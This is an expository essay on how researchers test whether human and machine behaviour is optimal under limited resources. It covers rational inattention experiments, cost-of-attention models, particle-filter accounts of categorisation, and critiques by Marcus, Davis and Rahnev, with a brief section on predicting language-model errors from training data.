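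So a measured distribution of totals is only part of an environment. We also need to know how the agent comes to see the evidence, which the 2006 study assumed. Marcus and Davis's alternatives rest on assumptions too, such as that people hear mostly about films now showing. Their criticism shows that "indistinguishable from optimal" depends on how people come to see the evidence, which nobody had measured, though it doesn't prove that people predict badly.

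Marcus and Davis's remaining example is a study of communication by Frank and Goodman (2012), in which people bet on which of three objects a speaker meant by a word such as "blue". In the study's model, the speaker chooses each word with a probability proportional to how specific it is. If "circle" fits one object and "blue" fits two, a speaker who means the blue circle says "circle" two thirds of the time. Marcus and Davis object that a speaker who wanted to be understood would always say "circle". When they gave the model's speaker that rule, the model fitted the bets much worse.

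Goodman, Frank and colleagues (2015), in *Relevant and Robust*, replied that they had used their rule consistently in their work on communication. Frank (2014), in *Response to Marcus & Davis (2013)*, wrote that a 2009 paper had already used the rule on separate data, that the model had no numerical parameters fitted to the bets, and that repeat experiments gave very similar results. Frank thought the remaining criticism was a request to test the model on more tasks.

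In *Still searching for principles*, Marcus and Davis concede that the rule was consistent within that line of work, but reply that models of other abilities use other rules, with no principle for choosing between them. They also re-examined a model of how infants reason about squeaky toys. The model assumes that babies consider four hypotheses, but Marcus and Davis counted 43 hypotheses that were about equally plausible, and over 7,500 possible models that were equally well motivated.

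Frank's answer rules out the suspicion that the researchers picked the rule to suit these bets, but it doesn't make the rule optimal, because a speaker who sometimes uses the vaguer word will be misunderstood more often. If researchers commit to a rule in advance, the model can make testable predictions even if the behaviour it describes isn't the best available. Frank (2013) had earlier acknowledged that many authors find optimality claims unfalsifiable because researchers rarely specify the problem independently.

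### Predicting errors from training data

The developer of a trained AI system has a record of the data and the objective used in training. In principle, this record settles which environments shaped the system, with no need to guess about ancestors. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to predict the mistakes of large language models. Because these models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text, largely from the internet, the paper predicts that they should do better on tasks that are common in such text, and when the right answer is itself a likely piece of text, even if neither should matter.

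One test was to decode a simple cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence but only 13% when it was an improbable one, although the procedure is the same in both cases. In 2024, the same group tested OpenAI's o1, a model trained further to reason before it answers. It did much better than GPT-4 on unusual tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letters of words, but it was still more accurate when the answer was probable.

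These predictions came from the training environment and could easily have failed, but they are weaker evidence of optimality. A perfect predictor of text would decode both kinds of message equally well, because the coded message determines the answer. The errors therefore make sense only for a system with limited capacity or incomplete training, and almost any learner does better on what it has practised most.

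GPT-4's training data are not public, so outsiders have to estimate how common a phrase or task was from other text. When training has several stages, as o1's did, each stage has its own environments and measure of success, so considering only text prediction leaves out part of what shaped the system.

### What counts as doing well

The film question had no announced payoff, so even the ideal guess depends on a goal the researchers chose. The median is best if the penalty is proportional to the size of the miss. If the penalty grows with the square of the miss, the best guess is the mean, which is γ/(γ − 1) times the current figure, or about $96 million. If only a near-exact answer counts, the best guess is the most probable total, just above $40 million. The machine and the environment are the same in all three cases.

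An experimenter can remove much of this freedom by announcing a payoff and showing people their scores, as Schumacher's team did in the experiments on ordering two responses. People may still care about something else, such as finishing early, but they then fall short of a standard set before anyone saw their behaviour.

When nobody sets a payoff, an observer can infer a person's preferences from their other choices. Bhui and colleagues describe the economist's standard of rationality, under which choices count as maximising a stable ordering of preferences if they satisfy certain consistency axioms. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should then choose tea over water. They might choose water instead, so the inferred preferences give a testable prediction. But the standard allows a person to want anything, including things that ruin their health.

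Biologists use fitness as the goal, roughly an organism's success in leaving descendants. An observer can't choose it just to make the organism look good, but it is hard to measure, and what raised fitness in the past may lower it now. Organisms also respond to stand-ins for fitness, such as sweetness. Eating a whole cake may be an excellent choice if the goal is pleasure. If the goal is fitness, it may be sensible where food is scarce and poor where food is plentiful. Accuracy and fitness can also conflict, since Bhui and colleagues note that false beliefs sometimes improve performance.

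For an AI system, the corresponding quantity is the *training loss*, the measure of error that training reduces. It is exact, and the developer can calculate it for any rival set of weights, but it may differ from what a user wants. Next-word prediction is scored on every word of ordinary text, and very little of that text is in cipher. A network could therefore have a lower loss than another and still be worse at decoding messages, so showing that a network is bounded-optimal for the training loss doesn't show that it is bounded-optimal for decoding.

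The weakest procedure is to infer the goal from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Many people think that a fair coin is more likely to land THTHTHHT than TTTTTTTT, although each sequence has a probability of 1 in 256. Tenenbaum and Griffiths suggested in 2001 that people are instead judging which sequence is better evidence that the coin is fair. Marcus and Davis reply that such reinterpretations need strong independent support, and make the same objection to Oaksford and Chater's account of the four-card problem. If people solve the wrong problem perfectly, they have still made a mistake, in understanding the question rather than in reasoning.

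An observer needs very little freedom to defend a wrong answer in this way. Suppose the observer may choose only how much worse it is to guess too low than too high. If each dollar too low is penalised r times as heavily as each dollar too high, the best guess has probability r/(1 + r) of being above the true total. A guess of $80 million for the $40 million film has about a 69% chance of being too high, so it is optimal if r is about 2.3. Every other guess above $40 million is optimal for some other value of r.

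The inferred goal is informative only if the observer applies it unchanged to other questions. If r stays at 2.3, the same person should say $20 million for a film that has taken $10 million, and about 90 years for the 75-year-old grandfather. If they say 80 years instead, the observer can infer a different r for lifespans, but then neither answer has tested anything.

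## Test choices when the cost of thinking is unknown

An observer who knows an agent's goal and environments may still not know its cost of thinking, such as how much effort a particular person needs to count coloured balls. If the observer can assign a different cost to each program, any behaviour the agent's machine can produce is optimal under some assignment of costs. But if the cost of thinking stays the same across decisions, the observer may find from only a few decisions that no cost makes them all optimal.

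Economists call models of this kind *rational inattention* models. A person can learn more before acting, but learning takes effort. The person chooses what to learn, and then what to do, to maximize the expected payoff minus the cost of learning. Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, worked out which mistakes such a person could make, without assuming anything about the cost, even its general form. To use this result, an observer doesn't need to know the cost, but does need to know the payoffs, the prior probability of each state of the world, and how often the person takes each action in each state.

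### Careless when it matters

Suppose a screen shows a mixture of red and blue balls, and someone has to say which colour is more common. Each colour is equally likely to be the right answer. A right answer pays 1 on some screens and 10 on others, and a wrong answer pays nothing. The person is right 90% of the time when a right answer pays 1, but only 60% of the time when it pays 10. For one screen of each kind, the average total is

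0.9 × 1 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.9

If the person had looked quickly at the 1-point screen and carefully at the 10-point screen, the average total would have been

0.6 × 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6

With or without the swap, the person takes one careful look and one quick look, so the total effort is the same. The swap therefore gains 2.7 however much effort each look takes.

We can also see this by trying to find a cost that fits. Let d be the extra cost of a careful look. On the 1-point screen, the careful look gained 0.3, so it was worth taking only if d was at most 0.3. On the 10-point screen, a careful look would have gained 3, so skipping it made sense only if d was at least 3. No value of d satisfies both conditions, and this is true whatever the exact utilities are, as long as the person values the larger reward more.

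If the accuracies were reversed, with 60% for 1 point and 90% for 10, any d between 0.3 and 3 would fit. The choices would be consistent with optimality, and the observer could use them to make a rough estimate of the cost.

### The two conditions

Caplin and Dean generalise this argument to any finite number of states, actions and decision problems. Let μ(ω) be the prior probability of state ω, P(a|ω) be how often the person takes action a in that state, and u(a, ω) be the resulting utility.

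One condition is *no improving action switches*. For every action a that the person sometimes takes, and every available alternative b,

Σ μ(ω) · P(a|ω) · u(a, ω) ≥ Σ μ(ω) · P(a|ω) · u(b, ω), summed over every state ω

The condition requires that, across all the occasions on which the person took action a, no other action would have earned more on average. Someone who is right about the balls only 30% of the time violates it, because giving the opposite answer every time would make them right 70% of the time. The cost of learning doesn't appear in the condition because the person has already incurred it by the time they act.

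The other condition is *no improving attention cycles*, which rules out the careless behaviour in the example. Let G(A, π) be the average payoff in problem A, before costs, from making the best use of information π. Take any list of problems A₁, …, A_J, and let π_j be the information the person used in problem A_j. Now give each problem the information from the next one on the list, and give the last problem the information from the first. The condition is that this never raises the total:

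Σ G(A_j, π_j) ≥ Σ G(A_j, π_{j+1}), summed over j from 1 to J, with π_{J+1} = π₁

An observer has to use the person's choices to infer what they learned. If someone is sometimes 95% sure and sometimes 65% sure but gives the same answer both times, the observer can infer only the average. The test is cautious because the full information is always worth at least as much as this blurred version. If moving the blurred version between problems would raise the total, moving the full version would too.

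It is easy to see why both conditions are necessary. An optimal person uses whatever they have learned as well as possible, which gives the action-switch condition. They must also prefer the information they chose in each problem to the information they chose in the next one, after costs. With K(π) for the cost of information π, this means

G(A_j, π_j) − K(π_j) ≥ G(A_j, π_{j+1}) − K(π_{j+1})

If we add these inequalities over the whole list, every cost appears once on each side and cancels, which leaves the attention-cycle condition.

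To show that the conditions are also sufficient, Caplin and Dean construct a cost function from any choices that satisfy both. They treat this as matching problems with pieces of information. The attention-cycle condition implies that the matching in the data has the highest possible total payoff. Koopmans and Beckmann proved in 1957 that the items in such a matching can be priced so that nobody would gain by changing items. Caplin and Dean use those prices as the costs. Information that the person never used gets an infinite cost, and the action-switch condition ensures that the person's actions make the best use of the information they did choose.

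Caplin and Dean prove that any choices meeting the two conditions also fit a cost function that looks less contrived than the one with infinite costs. In that function, paying no attention costs nothing, a less informative way of looking never costs more than a more informative one, and choosing randomly between two ways of looking costs no more than their average. Assuming these properties therefore rules out no further choices.

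### Let the cost vary

Now suppose the observer may assume a different cost of thinking for each problem. If a careful look costs no more than a quick one on the 1-point screen, the careful look is better there because it gains 0.3 points. If it costs 4 points more on the 10-point screen, the quick look is better there because the careful one would gain only 3. Under these assumptions, the person who was right 90% of the time on the 1-point screen and 60% on the 10-point screen is optimal on both.

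In general, if each problem has its own cost function, the attention-cycle condition no longer applies and only the action-switch condition remains. An observer might have good reason to think the cost functions differ. For example, some people get nervous when a lot is at stake and may find the same balls harder to count. But the observer needs separate evidence of the nervousness, such as a test of how the person performs under pressure, because otherwise the observer has added a free parameter for each problem.

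The rigged costs that could make any program optimal work in the same way. They applied to a program's whole pattern of behaviour, so the observer could assign no cost to being careful with small rewards and careless with large ones, and a high cost to everything else. Caplin and Dean's cost applies to the information used in one decision. It doesn't depend on the reward, and the costs of separate decisions are added together.

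Their conditions also assume that the machine has certain abilities. The person who is right 30% of the time violates the action-switch condition because they could give the opposite answer without any extra thinking. A device with crossed output wires might be unable to run any program that reverses its answers, and then it could be bounded-optimal with 30% accuracy. Similarly, the attention-cycle condition assumes that the agent could have used its careful look in the other problem.

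### Looking harder for bigger prizes

*Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2018) reports laboratory tests of these conditions, building on experiments from earlier drafts of Caplin and Dean's work. People saw screens of 100 red and blue balls and chose between actions whose payoffs depended on the number of red ones. There was no time limit, so anyone could count the balls, and a few people did. Those who finished early had to stay until the whole group had finished.

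In the main test, 52 people had to say whether 49 or 51 of the balls were red. Both numbers were equally likely. A right answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 "probability points", each worth a one-percentage-point chance of winning $40. For someone who maximises expected utility, the value of these points is proportional to their number, however much that person cares about money. Each person answered 50 questions at each reward level.

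In this design, the action-switch condition requires only that people be more likely to answer "49" when there are 49 red balls than when there are 51. The attention-cycle condition requires that accuracy not fall as the reward rises. Average accuracy rose from 67% with a reward of 5 points to 75% with a reward of 95 points. Of the 52 people, 81% showed no significant violation of either condition, 17% violated only the attention-cycle condition, and 2% violated only the action-switch condition.

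The 81% pass rate is less impressive than it sounds. With 50 answers at each reward, chance alone typically shifts the difference between two accuracies by about nine percentage points, so a modest fall in someone's accuracy would not count as a significant violation. Someone who guessed on every screen would also usually pass. Dean and Neligh themselves call the setting undemanding. Still, average accuracy could have fallen as the rewards grew, and nearly a fifth of individuals did fail.

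Another experiment gives stronger evidence that people adjust how much they learn. Dean and Neligh had 28 people choose between a safe option worth 50 points and an option b, which was worth 30 or 40 points if there were 49 red balls and 52 or 55 if there were 51, depending on the group. People could gain at most 5 points by looking carefully, so they had little reason to. Dean and Neligh then added an option worth 100 points if there were 49 red balls and nothing if there were 51. This made it worth finding out the number, and people who found that it was 51 had a reason to choose b. When there were 51 red balls, b's share of choices rose from 28.3% to 55.6%. If people had the same information in both cases, adding an option could not have raised b's share.

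Dean and Neligh also ran an experiment in which the attention-cycle condition "has no bite". They told 54 people that the chance of 47 red balls rather than 53 was 50%, 60%, 75% or 85%, and paid $10 for a right answer. Caplin and Dean's theory allows the cost of information to depend on these prior probabilities, so changes in how carefully people looked could not refute it. Only the action-switch condition applied. Nobody violated it significantly at 50%, 2% of people did at 60% and at 75%, and 11% did at 85%. These results depend on people having believed the probabilities they were told.

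### Committing to a particular cost

An observer can rule out more by specifying what the cost looks like. The most popular choice in economics uses *Shannon entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. If someone gives each state a probability γ(ω), their entropy is

H(γ) = −Σ γ(ω) · ln γ(ω)

The cost of information is then a constant, κ, times the amount by which it reduces entropy on average. Once we know κ, we can predict how accurate a person will be at every reward. For two equally likely states and a reward of r points, the best accuracy, p, satisfies

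ln(p/(1 − p)) = r/κ

An accuracy of 67% at 5 points gives a κ of about 7.1, which predicts an accuracy of over 99% at 40 points, but people averaged 71%. Averages can mislead because people differ, so Dean and Neligh also compared each person's accuracy at different rewards. In 66 of 221 comparisons, accuracy rose significantly more slowly than Shannon costs predict, and in 8 it rose significantly faster. The pattern remained after they excluded everyone who had violated the two general conditions.

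Shannon costs also fail because they don't depend on how similar two states look. In one experiment, 23 people had to say whether there were more than 50 red balls. In the version with the widest range, there could be anywhere from 41 to 60. The payoffs were the same for 51 red balls as for 60, so Shannon costs predict equally many mistakes for both, but people made more mistakes when the number was near 50. The models that fitted best let accuracy respond more flexibly to rewards and made similar states harder to tell apart.

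Shannon costs belong to a wider family, called *posterior-separable* costs, which can use measures of uncertainty other than entropy. Most of the costs in this family that economists use predict that if the prior probabilities change, a person who still pays attention will end up exactly as sure as before. Someone whose new prior already makes them surer than looking did before should stop looking and always give the likelier answer. In the experiment with different priors, 27% to 35% of the people who should have stopped looking always gave that answer, compared with 0% to 13% of the others. The difference is in the predicted direction, but most people who should have stopped looking did not.

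*Attention and Social Learning* (2026) tests the family in another way. People studied a grid, made a guess, and then saw another participant's answer. With posterior-separable costs, the model predicts that anyone who pays any attention to the grid will stick to their guess. About 20% of those who spent at least ten seconds on the grid changed their guess after seeing a different answer. This result doesn't refute the general theory, because time spent on the grid is only indirect evidence of effort, and other kinds of attention cost could explain the switching more easily.

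### A fixed capacity

The strict definition of bounded optimality has no cost for each computation, only a limit on what the machine can do. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, developed a test for this case. They suppose that a person can learn in any way within a fixed set, at no cost. Whatever the person did in one problem, they could then have done in any other. So for every pair of problems i and j, the choices must satisfy

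G(A_i, π_i) ≥ G(A_i, π_j)

This is stricter than Caplin and Dean's two conditions together. In the experiment with four rewards, it requires accuracy to be the same at every reward. People earned an average of 3.34 points on the 5-point screens, but would have earned 3.55 if they had been as accurate as they were on the 40-point screens. They were evidently capable of that accuracy, so they were not making the best use of a fixed capacity on each screen.

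Caplin and colleagues also found significant failures in other experiments, where people counted balls or said which shape appeared most often. But when people judged the size of an angle, higher rewards often did not improve performance, and the data gave no strong evidence against a fixed capacity. Perhaps people can see an angle about as well as they ever will after a brief look, while counting always improves with effort.

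| What the observer assumes about the cost | What the claim rules out when only the reward varies | What happened with 49 or 51 red balls |
|---|---|---|
| It may differ at each reward | Misusing what one has learned | 2% of people significantly violated this |
| It is unknown but the same at every reward | Also lower accuracy at higher rewards | 81% of people had no significant violation |
| There is none, only a fixed capacity for each screen | Also higher accuracy at higher rewards | Average accuracy rose from 67% to 75% |
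| It is proportional to the reduction in Shannon entropy | Every rate of improvement but one, for a given κ | Accuracy rose too slowly in 66 of 221 comparisons |

People may still be bounded-optimal even though the fixed-capacity model fails. Someone with a limited stock of energy for the whole session should save some for the 95-point screens, even if using energy has no other drawback. Swapping careful and quick looks between equally common screens would leave the total energy unchanged, so this person would still satisfy the attention-cycle condition. An observer therefore has to know whether the limit applies to each decision or to the whole session before testing for a fixed capacity.

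Caplin and colleagues also report an earlier test on a machine-learning system that identifies pneumonia from chest X-rays. Its predictions satisfied the two general conditions but not the condition for a fixed capacity. When trained on one measure of error, the system learned predictions that would have scored better on a second measure than those it learned when trained on the second measure itself. If the network's design was the same each time, this is direct evidence that better weights existed and training had not found them.

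### Shoppers whose goals are unknown

Economists had long used a similar test on shoppers. Suppose apples cost $1 and loaves $2 on Monday, and a shopper buys one apple and two loaves for $5. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys two apples and one loaf, again for $5. On each day, the other day's basket would have cost only $4. If the shopper always prefers having more, Monday's purchase implies that they like Monday's basket better and Tuesday's implies the opposite, so no fixed utility function fits both purchases.

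Many purchases fit some utility function, but maximising that function might be too hard for any real shopper. A shop with 30 different items offers over a billion possible baskets, even if nobody buys more than one of each. It seems natural to require that the shopper be able to maximise their utility function, and to expect this to rule out some purchases that ordinary consumer theory allows.

Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2010), in *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics*, conclude that computational constraints have "no empirical consequences whatsoever" for consumer choice. They prove that if a set of purchases fits any utility function, it also fits one that the shopper could maximise in strongly polynomial time. This means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, and doesn't depend on how many digits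 the prices have.

This is compatible with Caplin and Dean's result because the two tests have different unknowns. *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) shows that the tests have closely related mathematical forms, with attention taking the place of purchases. The observer knows the utility function and looks for a cost in the attention test, but knows the prices and looks for a utility function in the shopping test. Requiring an easy utility function rules out some goals the shopper might have, but any set of purchases that fit some goal before still fits at least one.

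The limits also serve different purposes in the two theories. The cost of attention allows for mistakes, since without it people who could count the balls would always give the right answer. The attention-cycle condition restricts which mistakes the cost can explain. Echenique and colleagues start with shoppers who make no mistakes by their own standards and ask whether those shoppers could have done this with limited computing power. Their result doesn't make consumer theory vacuous, because the theory still rules out the apples-and-loaves example.

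If an experimenter instead told shoppers how many points each item was worth, their goal would be known. A basket that scored less than the best affordable one would be a visible mistake, so the experiment could disprove a claim about how much a shopper can work out in a minute. The claim would have to include an actual time limit, since "polynomial time" describes only how the work grows as problems get larger.

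*On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) also examines computational limits, but with a goal that is fixed from the start. The decision-maker knows exactly how a signal arises but has to work out what it implies, like an investor who understands a company's accounting and has to interpret its report. Liu proves, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no efficient program can always choose the best action, unless one action is best in every state. This holds even when only two signals are possible. If an efficient program has to perform well after every signal, it also cannot guarantee a better result than it could achieve by ignoring the signal.

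People can satisfy the action-switch condition without working out everything that the evidence in front of them implies, so Liu's theorem doesn't mean that real people must violate it. A screen of balls contains everything needed for a perfect answer, but Dean and Neligh's test is based only on what a person's choices reveal. If someone stops counting halfway, the test treats the uncounted balls as something the person never learned.

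Outside the laboratory, the harder problem is usually finding out what people believed and wanted. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) points out that these tests apply where the researcher knows people's prior beliefs and the payoffs of their options. Suppose someone researches a $10 kettle carefully but buys a $1,000 sofa after a quick look. They might have misjudged which choice needed more attention, or they might have known that all the sofas in the shop were equally good.

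## Revise the assumed limits after a failed prediction

When people do worse than the best program for the machine they are assumed to have, researchers usually keep the assumption of optimality and change the machine. Lieder and Griffiths recommend a cycle in which researchers may also change the problem the mind is supposed to be solving, and then derive the best program again. The cycle ends when the predictions are accurate enough or the researchers have made a reasonable attempt to include the relevant limits.

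Fleig-Goldstein compares this cycle to the way astronomers used Newton's theory of gravity. After accounting for how Jupiter and Saturn affect each other, they noticed that Uranus was slightly off its predicted position. They inferred that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Similarly, adding a newly discovered mental limit to a model may reveal the next gap between people's behaviour and the best program's.

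The same reasoning has also misled astronomers. Urbain Le Verrier, who had predicted Neptune's position, later proposed a planet called Vulcan to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Nobody found Vulcan, and Einstein's theory of gravity explained the orbit without it. Each proposed planet fitted the orbit it was meant to explain, but astronomers saw only Neptune through a telescope. A newly proposed mental limit likewise needs evidence other than the failed prediction that prompted it.

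### Sorting insects

Fleig-Goldstein's main example is John Anderson's model of how people sort things into categories. Suppose you have seen several insects, some of which stung you, and you have to guess whether a new one will sting. In Anderson's analysis, the ideal program calculates the probability of every way of sorting the insects seen so far into groups, and bases its guess on all of them. But there are 115,975 ways to sort just ten insects, so people can't be doing this.

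Anderson proposed that people keep only one grouping in mind. They put each new insect in the group where it most probably belongs, or start a new group, and never reconsider earlier choices. Anderson's reasons for this didn't depend on any one experiment. People need to make predictions all the time, not just after long deliberation, and they tend to see an object as belonging to one particular category. The model also matched a wide range of findings from over two decades of experiments. But Anderson had not shown that keeping the single most probable grouping was the best use of a limited mind.

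In one experiment, people's groupings clearly differed from those of Anderson's algorithm. The ideal program gives the same answer whatever order the objects arrive in, but Anderson's algorithm can be misled by the first few. Anderson and Matessa showed 40 people 16 objects in one of two orders. The first eight objects emphasised two of the features in one order and two different features in the other. People then divided all 16 objects into two groups of eight. Anderson's algorithm always divides them by a feature that the order emphasised, but only 25 of the 40 people (62.5%) did so.

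In *Rational approximations to rational models*, Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro (2010) replaced Anderson's algorithm with a *particle filter*, a statistical method for updating beliefs as data arrive. The program keeps a fixed number of groupings, called particles. For each new object, it picks the next set of groupings at random, with more probable ones more likely to be picked. With many particles, it comes close to the ideal program. With one particle, it works like Anderson's algorithm, except that it sometimes picks a less probable grouping.

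The one-particle program showed the order effect in 63% of runs, and a program with 100 particles showed it in 52%. Of the 40 people tested, 25 showed the effect, almost exactly the one-particle rate. The human result is good evidence that people don't all follow Anderson's algorithm, but weak evidence for one particle over 100. At the 100-particle rate, about 21 of the 40 people would show the effect, and chance could easily produce a difference of four.

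Sanborn and colleagues tested the revised model on other data. In an experiment with unfamiliar objects, Anderson's algorithm matched people's ratings slightly better than the one-particle program, with a correlation of 0.95 against 0.90. In an experiment with colours, the two were almost equal. The one-particle program did better on a set of experiments in which each category included a misfit that looked like a member of the other category. People tended to put the misfits in the wrong category at first and the right one later. Anderson's algorithm showed this change only when the researchers averaged many runs, because it kept its early grouping throughout any single run. The one-particle program could show the change within a run, and it fitted the data better at all 80 combinations of settings tested.

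More than one experiment therefore supports the randomness in the revised model. This randomness also explains why people's choices often match the ideal program's probabilities. If that program gives one grouping a probability of 90% and another 10%, about 90% of people choose the first and 10% the second, as they would if each person drew a single grouping at random with those probabilities. Matching the probabilities makes people right only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), whereas always choosing the first grouping would make them right 90% of the time.

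There is less evidence that people keep exactly one particle, because Sanborn and colleagues compared only one particle with 100. They also didn't show that one is optimal. A particle filter approaches the ideal program as the number of particles grows, so this convergence doesn't justify using only one.

### The price of a particle

Icard (2014), in *Toward Boundedly Rational Analysis*, tested whether a program with one particle is optimal. In computer simulations, each program saw a series of objects and then guessed a hidden feature of a new one, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Icard also included a simple "reflex" program. It guesses at random about unfamiliar objects and otherwise gives the answer that has been most common for that object. These are the average scores before any cost of computation:

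| Program | 3 objects, 3 features | 8 objects, 5 features | 30 objects, 3 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particle | 0.573 | 0.603 | 0.625 |
| Two particles | 0.596 | 0.623 | 0.629 |
| Five particles | 0.606 | 0.626 | 0.642 |
| Ten particles | 0.608 | 0.640 | 0.662 |
| Anderson's algorithm | 0.601 | 0.626 | 0.656 |
| Reflex program | 0.561 | 0.555 | 0.654 |

Ten particles always did best, and one particle always did worse than Anderson's algorithm. If particles use no resources, people who use one are not optimal. Icard answered that particles probably do use some. In a passage Fleig-Goldstein quotes, Icard calculates that a second particle is worth keeping only if the resources it uses are worth less than about 1–2% of the difference in value between a right and a wrong answer.

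The table also shows how much this price can explain. Suppose every particle costs the same. After three objects, ten particles are best if each costs less than 0.04% of the value of a right answer, and five are best if each costs between 0.04% and 0.33%. Two are best between 0.33% and 2.3%, and one is best above that. An observer who is free to choose the price can therefore call any of the four numbers optimal. After eight objects, the observer can rule out only five particles. (Each score averages 10,000 runs, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.)

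Icard also had to explain why people don't always pick the most probable grouping. Anderson's algorithm does, and it beat the one-particle program by about 2–3% of the value of a right answer. Icard argues that computation in the brain is already noisy, so always picking the most probable grouping would take extra effort. Removing the noise isn't worthwhile if that effort outweighs the gain.

*Noise in Cognition* offers some independent support for the idea that the mind's computations are noisy. It argues that most of the randomness in people's judgments may arise in the computations themselves, rather than in the senses or muscles. But this doesn't tell us what resources the mind would need to remove the noise. Icard also found that if new objects are more likely to belong to existing groups, the one-particle program beats Anderson's algorithm even when removing noise takes no resources.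 The resources we infer therefore depend on what we assume about the environment.

After 30 objects, the reflex program scored higher than the programs with one, two or five particles, and it probably uses the least computation of the six. Icard concludes only tentatively that between one and five particles would be optimal under reasonable assumptions about the computation each program needs.

When Fleig-Goldstein reviewed the case in 2026, nobody had tested either cost on other data, and the review left this step to future research. One test would be to raise the reward for a right answer. Suppose a particle costs 2.5% of the original reward, so that one particle is best after three objects. If the reward becomes ten times as large and a particle takes the same effort, its cost falls to 0.25% of the reward, and five particles become best. People should then come closer to the ideal program.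 If they don't, either the assumed cost was wrong or they aren't adjusting to it optimally.

Another test is to try the same number of particles on a different task. If that number is a fixed limit of the mind, it should not need refitting. Causal learning is one possible task, because the order of the evidence matters there too, and Abbott and Griffiths applied particle filters to it in *Exploring the Influence of Particle Filter Parameters on Order Effects*.

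A mismatch can also mean that the researcher left out a better program. Earlier work had shown that drawing a single random sample before deciding can be optimal if each sample carries a high penalty. Icard simulated many decisions and compared programs that each draw a fixed number of samples. The best of these drew two or three and scored 67.4 on average. Icard then added a program that first checks the penalty per sample and then chooses how many to draw. It scored 68.5, even with one sample's penalty deducted for the check. An observer who had considered only the original programs would have wrongly called the best of them optimal.

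### Three objections from Rahnev

In a 2020 commentary on Lieder and Griffiths, the psychologist Dobromir Rahnev objects to treating the results of this cycle as evidence that people are rational. Lieder and Griffiths present optimality as a research tool, but they also write that people's ways of deciding appear to be "surprisingly resource-rational". Rahnev gives three reasons why their method can't support this conclusion.

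One is that the method is too flexible. A researcher who keeps trying new limits and new mental operations will usually find some combination that makes people look nearly rational. Rahnev's example is that people give too little weight to probabilities they have been told. Suppose someone will pay at most $7 for an 80% chance of winning $10. They may perceive 80% as 70% and then choose perfectly, or they may perceive it correctly and choose badly. Both accounts fit the choice. To claim that the person is rational, Rahnev argues, a researcher needs a model fixed in advance with no free parameters, so here they would have to measure how each person distorts probabilities before looking at their choices. Rahnev adds that very few studies do this. (Howes and colleagues' study of people responding to two signals was an exception, because they measured how much each person's timing varied on other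 data.)

Rahnev also points out that laboratory tasks are among the simplest that people face. People often fall short of optimal performance even on these, and doing well on them wouldn't show that people are rational in the far more complicated world outside the lab.

The remaining objection is that, in the strictest sense, we will never be able to test whether any behaviour is optimal. The environments that shaped people and their ancestors are hard to specify, and without a full description of them nobody can work out the truly optimal program.

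Rahnev still thinks the method is useful. Most people would sprint 60 metres but jog 1,000, so they clearly adapt to their limits. A jogger is unlikely to choose the perfect pace, but knowing how fast their muscles tire will help us predict the pace they choose. Rahnev asks researchers to test any newly proposed limit with independent data, ideally under new conditions.

Lieder and Griffiths accept nearly all of this. They reply that the assumption helps them find mental mechanisms even if people are only roughly resource-rational. They add that claims of irrationality face the same difficulties, since a critic must know what people's resources are to show that they waste them. They acknowledge that researchers might publish only the analyses that work, but say they have seen no evidence of this.

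This is a good defence of the method, but it gives up the claim Rahnev attacked. A successful model is then at most evidence for the limits it includes, not for optimality.

### Updating in the wrong direction

A shortage of time or memory can explain why people respond too little to evidence. In another commentary, Eric Mandelbaum and colleagues describe cases in which people revise their beliefs in the opposite direction from the one that is correct under Bayes's rule. They argue that limited resources don't obviously explain these cases.

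One case is *belief polarisation*. In a 1975 study, people who believed that Jesus was the Son of God read a fake news report about newly discovered letters in which the New Testament's writers admitted to fraud. Those who accepted the report then held this belief more strongly, while those who rejected it did not change their beliefs. Some Bayesian models explain milder polarisation by supposing that people distrust the source, but the readers whose belief grew stronger had accepted the report.

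The other case is the size–weight illusion. If two objects weigh the same, the smaller one feels heavier, even though people expect larger objects to weigh more. In a 2019 version of the experiment, people lifted a 250-gram box and then lifted it together with two identical-looking 30-gram boxes. They said the single box felt heavier than all three together, even though the three included that box and so had to weigh more.

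Lieder and Griffiths reply that a simple Bayesian model can produce this. In their model, people estimate volume and density separately, shift each estimate towards what is typical, and multiply the two. Suppose the typical volume is two boxes and the typical density is 180 grams per box. If people shift their volume estimate three quarters of the way towards the typical value and their density estimate halfway, the single box seems to weigh 1.75 × 215, or about 376 grams. The three together seem to weigh 2.25 × 142, or about 319 grams, so the illusion appears. If people shift both estimates halfway, the single box seems to weigh about 323 grams and the three about 354, so there is no illusion.

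The explanation therefore depends on what people think is typical and how strongly that belief affects each estimate. Lieder and Griffiths assume suitable values for both. Someone could test the explanation by asking people to judge volume and density separately and measuring these values. Until then, Lieder and Griffiths have shown only that some prior beliefs would produce the illusion, not that people have them. They have also explained the illusion by changing the assumed beliefs about the environment, not by finding a limited resource.

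### Which constraints?

Fleig-Goldstein defines a constraint broadly, as any psychological factor that lowers performance, and this definition would cover even these cases. Whatever makes the single box feel heavier would be a constraint, and researchers would have to find out what it is.

In the second of two 2026 papers, Fleig-Goldstein argues that researchers should begin with as few constraints as possible. The argument uses formal learning theory, a branch of philosophy and mathematics that studies which methods of inquiry eventually reach the truth, and it relies on a difference in what evidence can show.

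If someone's memory has a limit, a long enough list will eventually reveal it. But no number of perfectly remembered lists can prove that there is no limit, because the next list might be too long. A researcher who assumes there is no limit until the person fails will therefore reach the right answer either way and never abandon it.

Now suppose the researcher starts by assuming a limit. If they never drop that assumption, they will always be wrong about a person who has no limit. If they drop it after, say, 1,000 perfect lists, the person may have a limit that shows only on the 1,001st, and the researcher would then have to return to an assumption that was true from the start.

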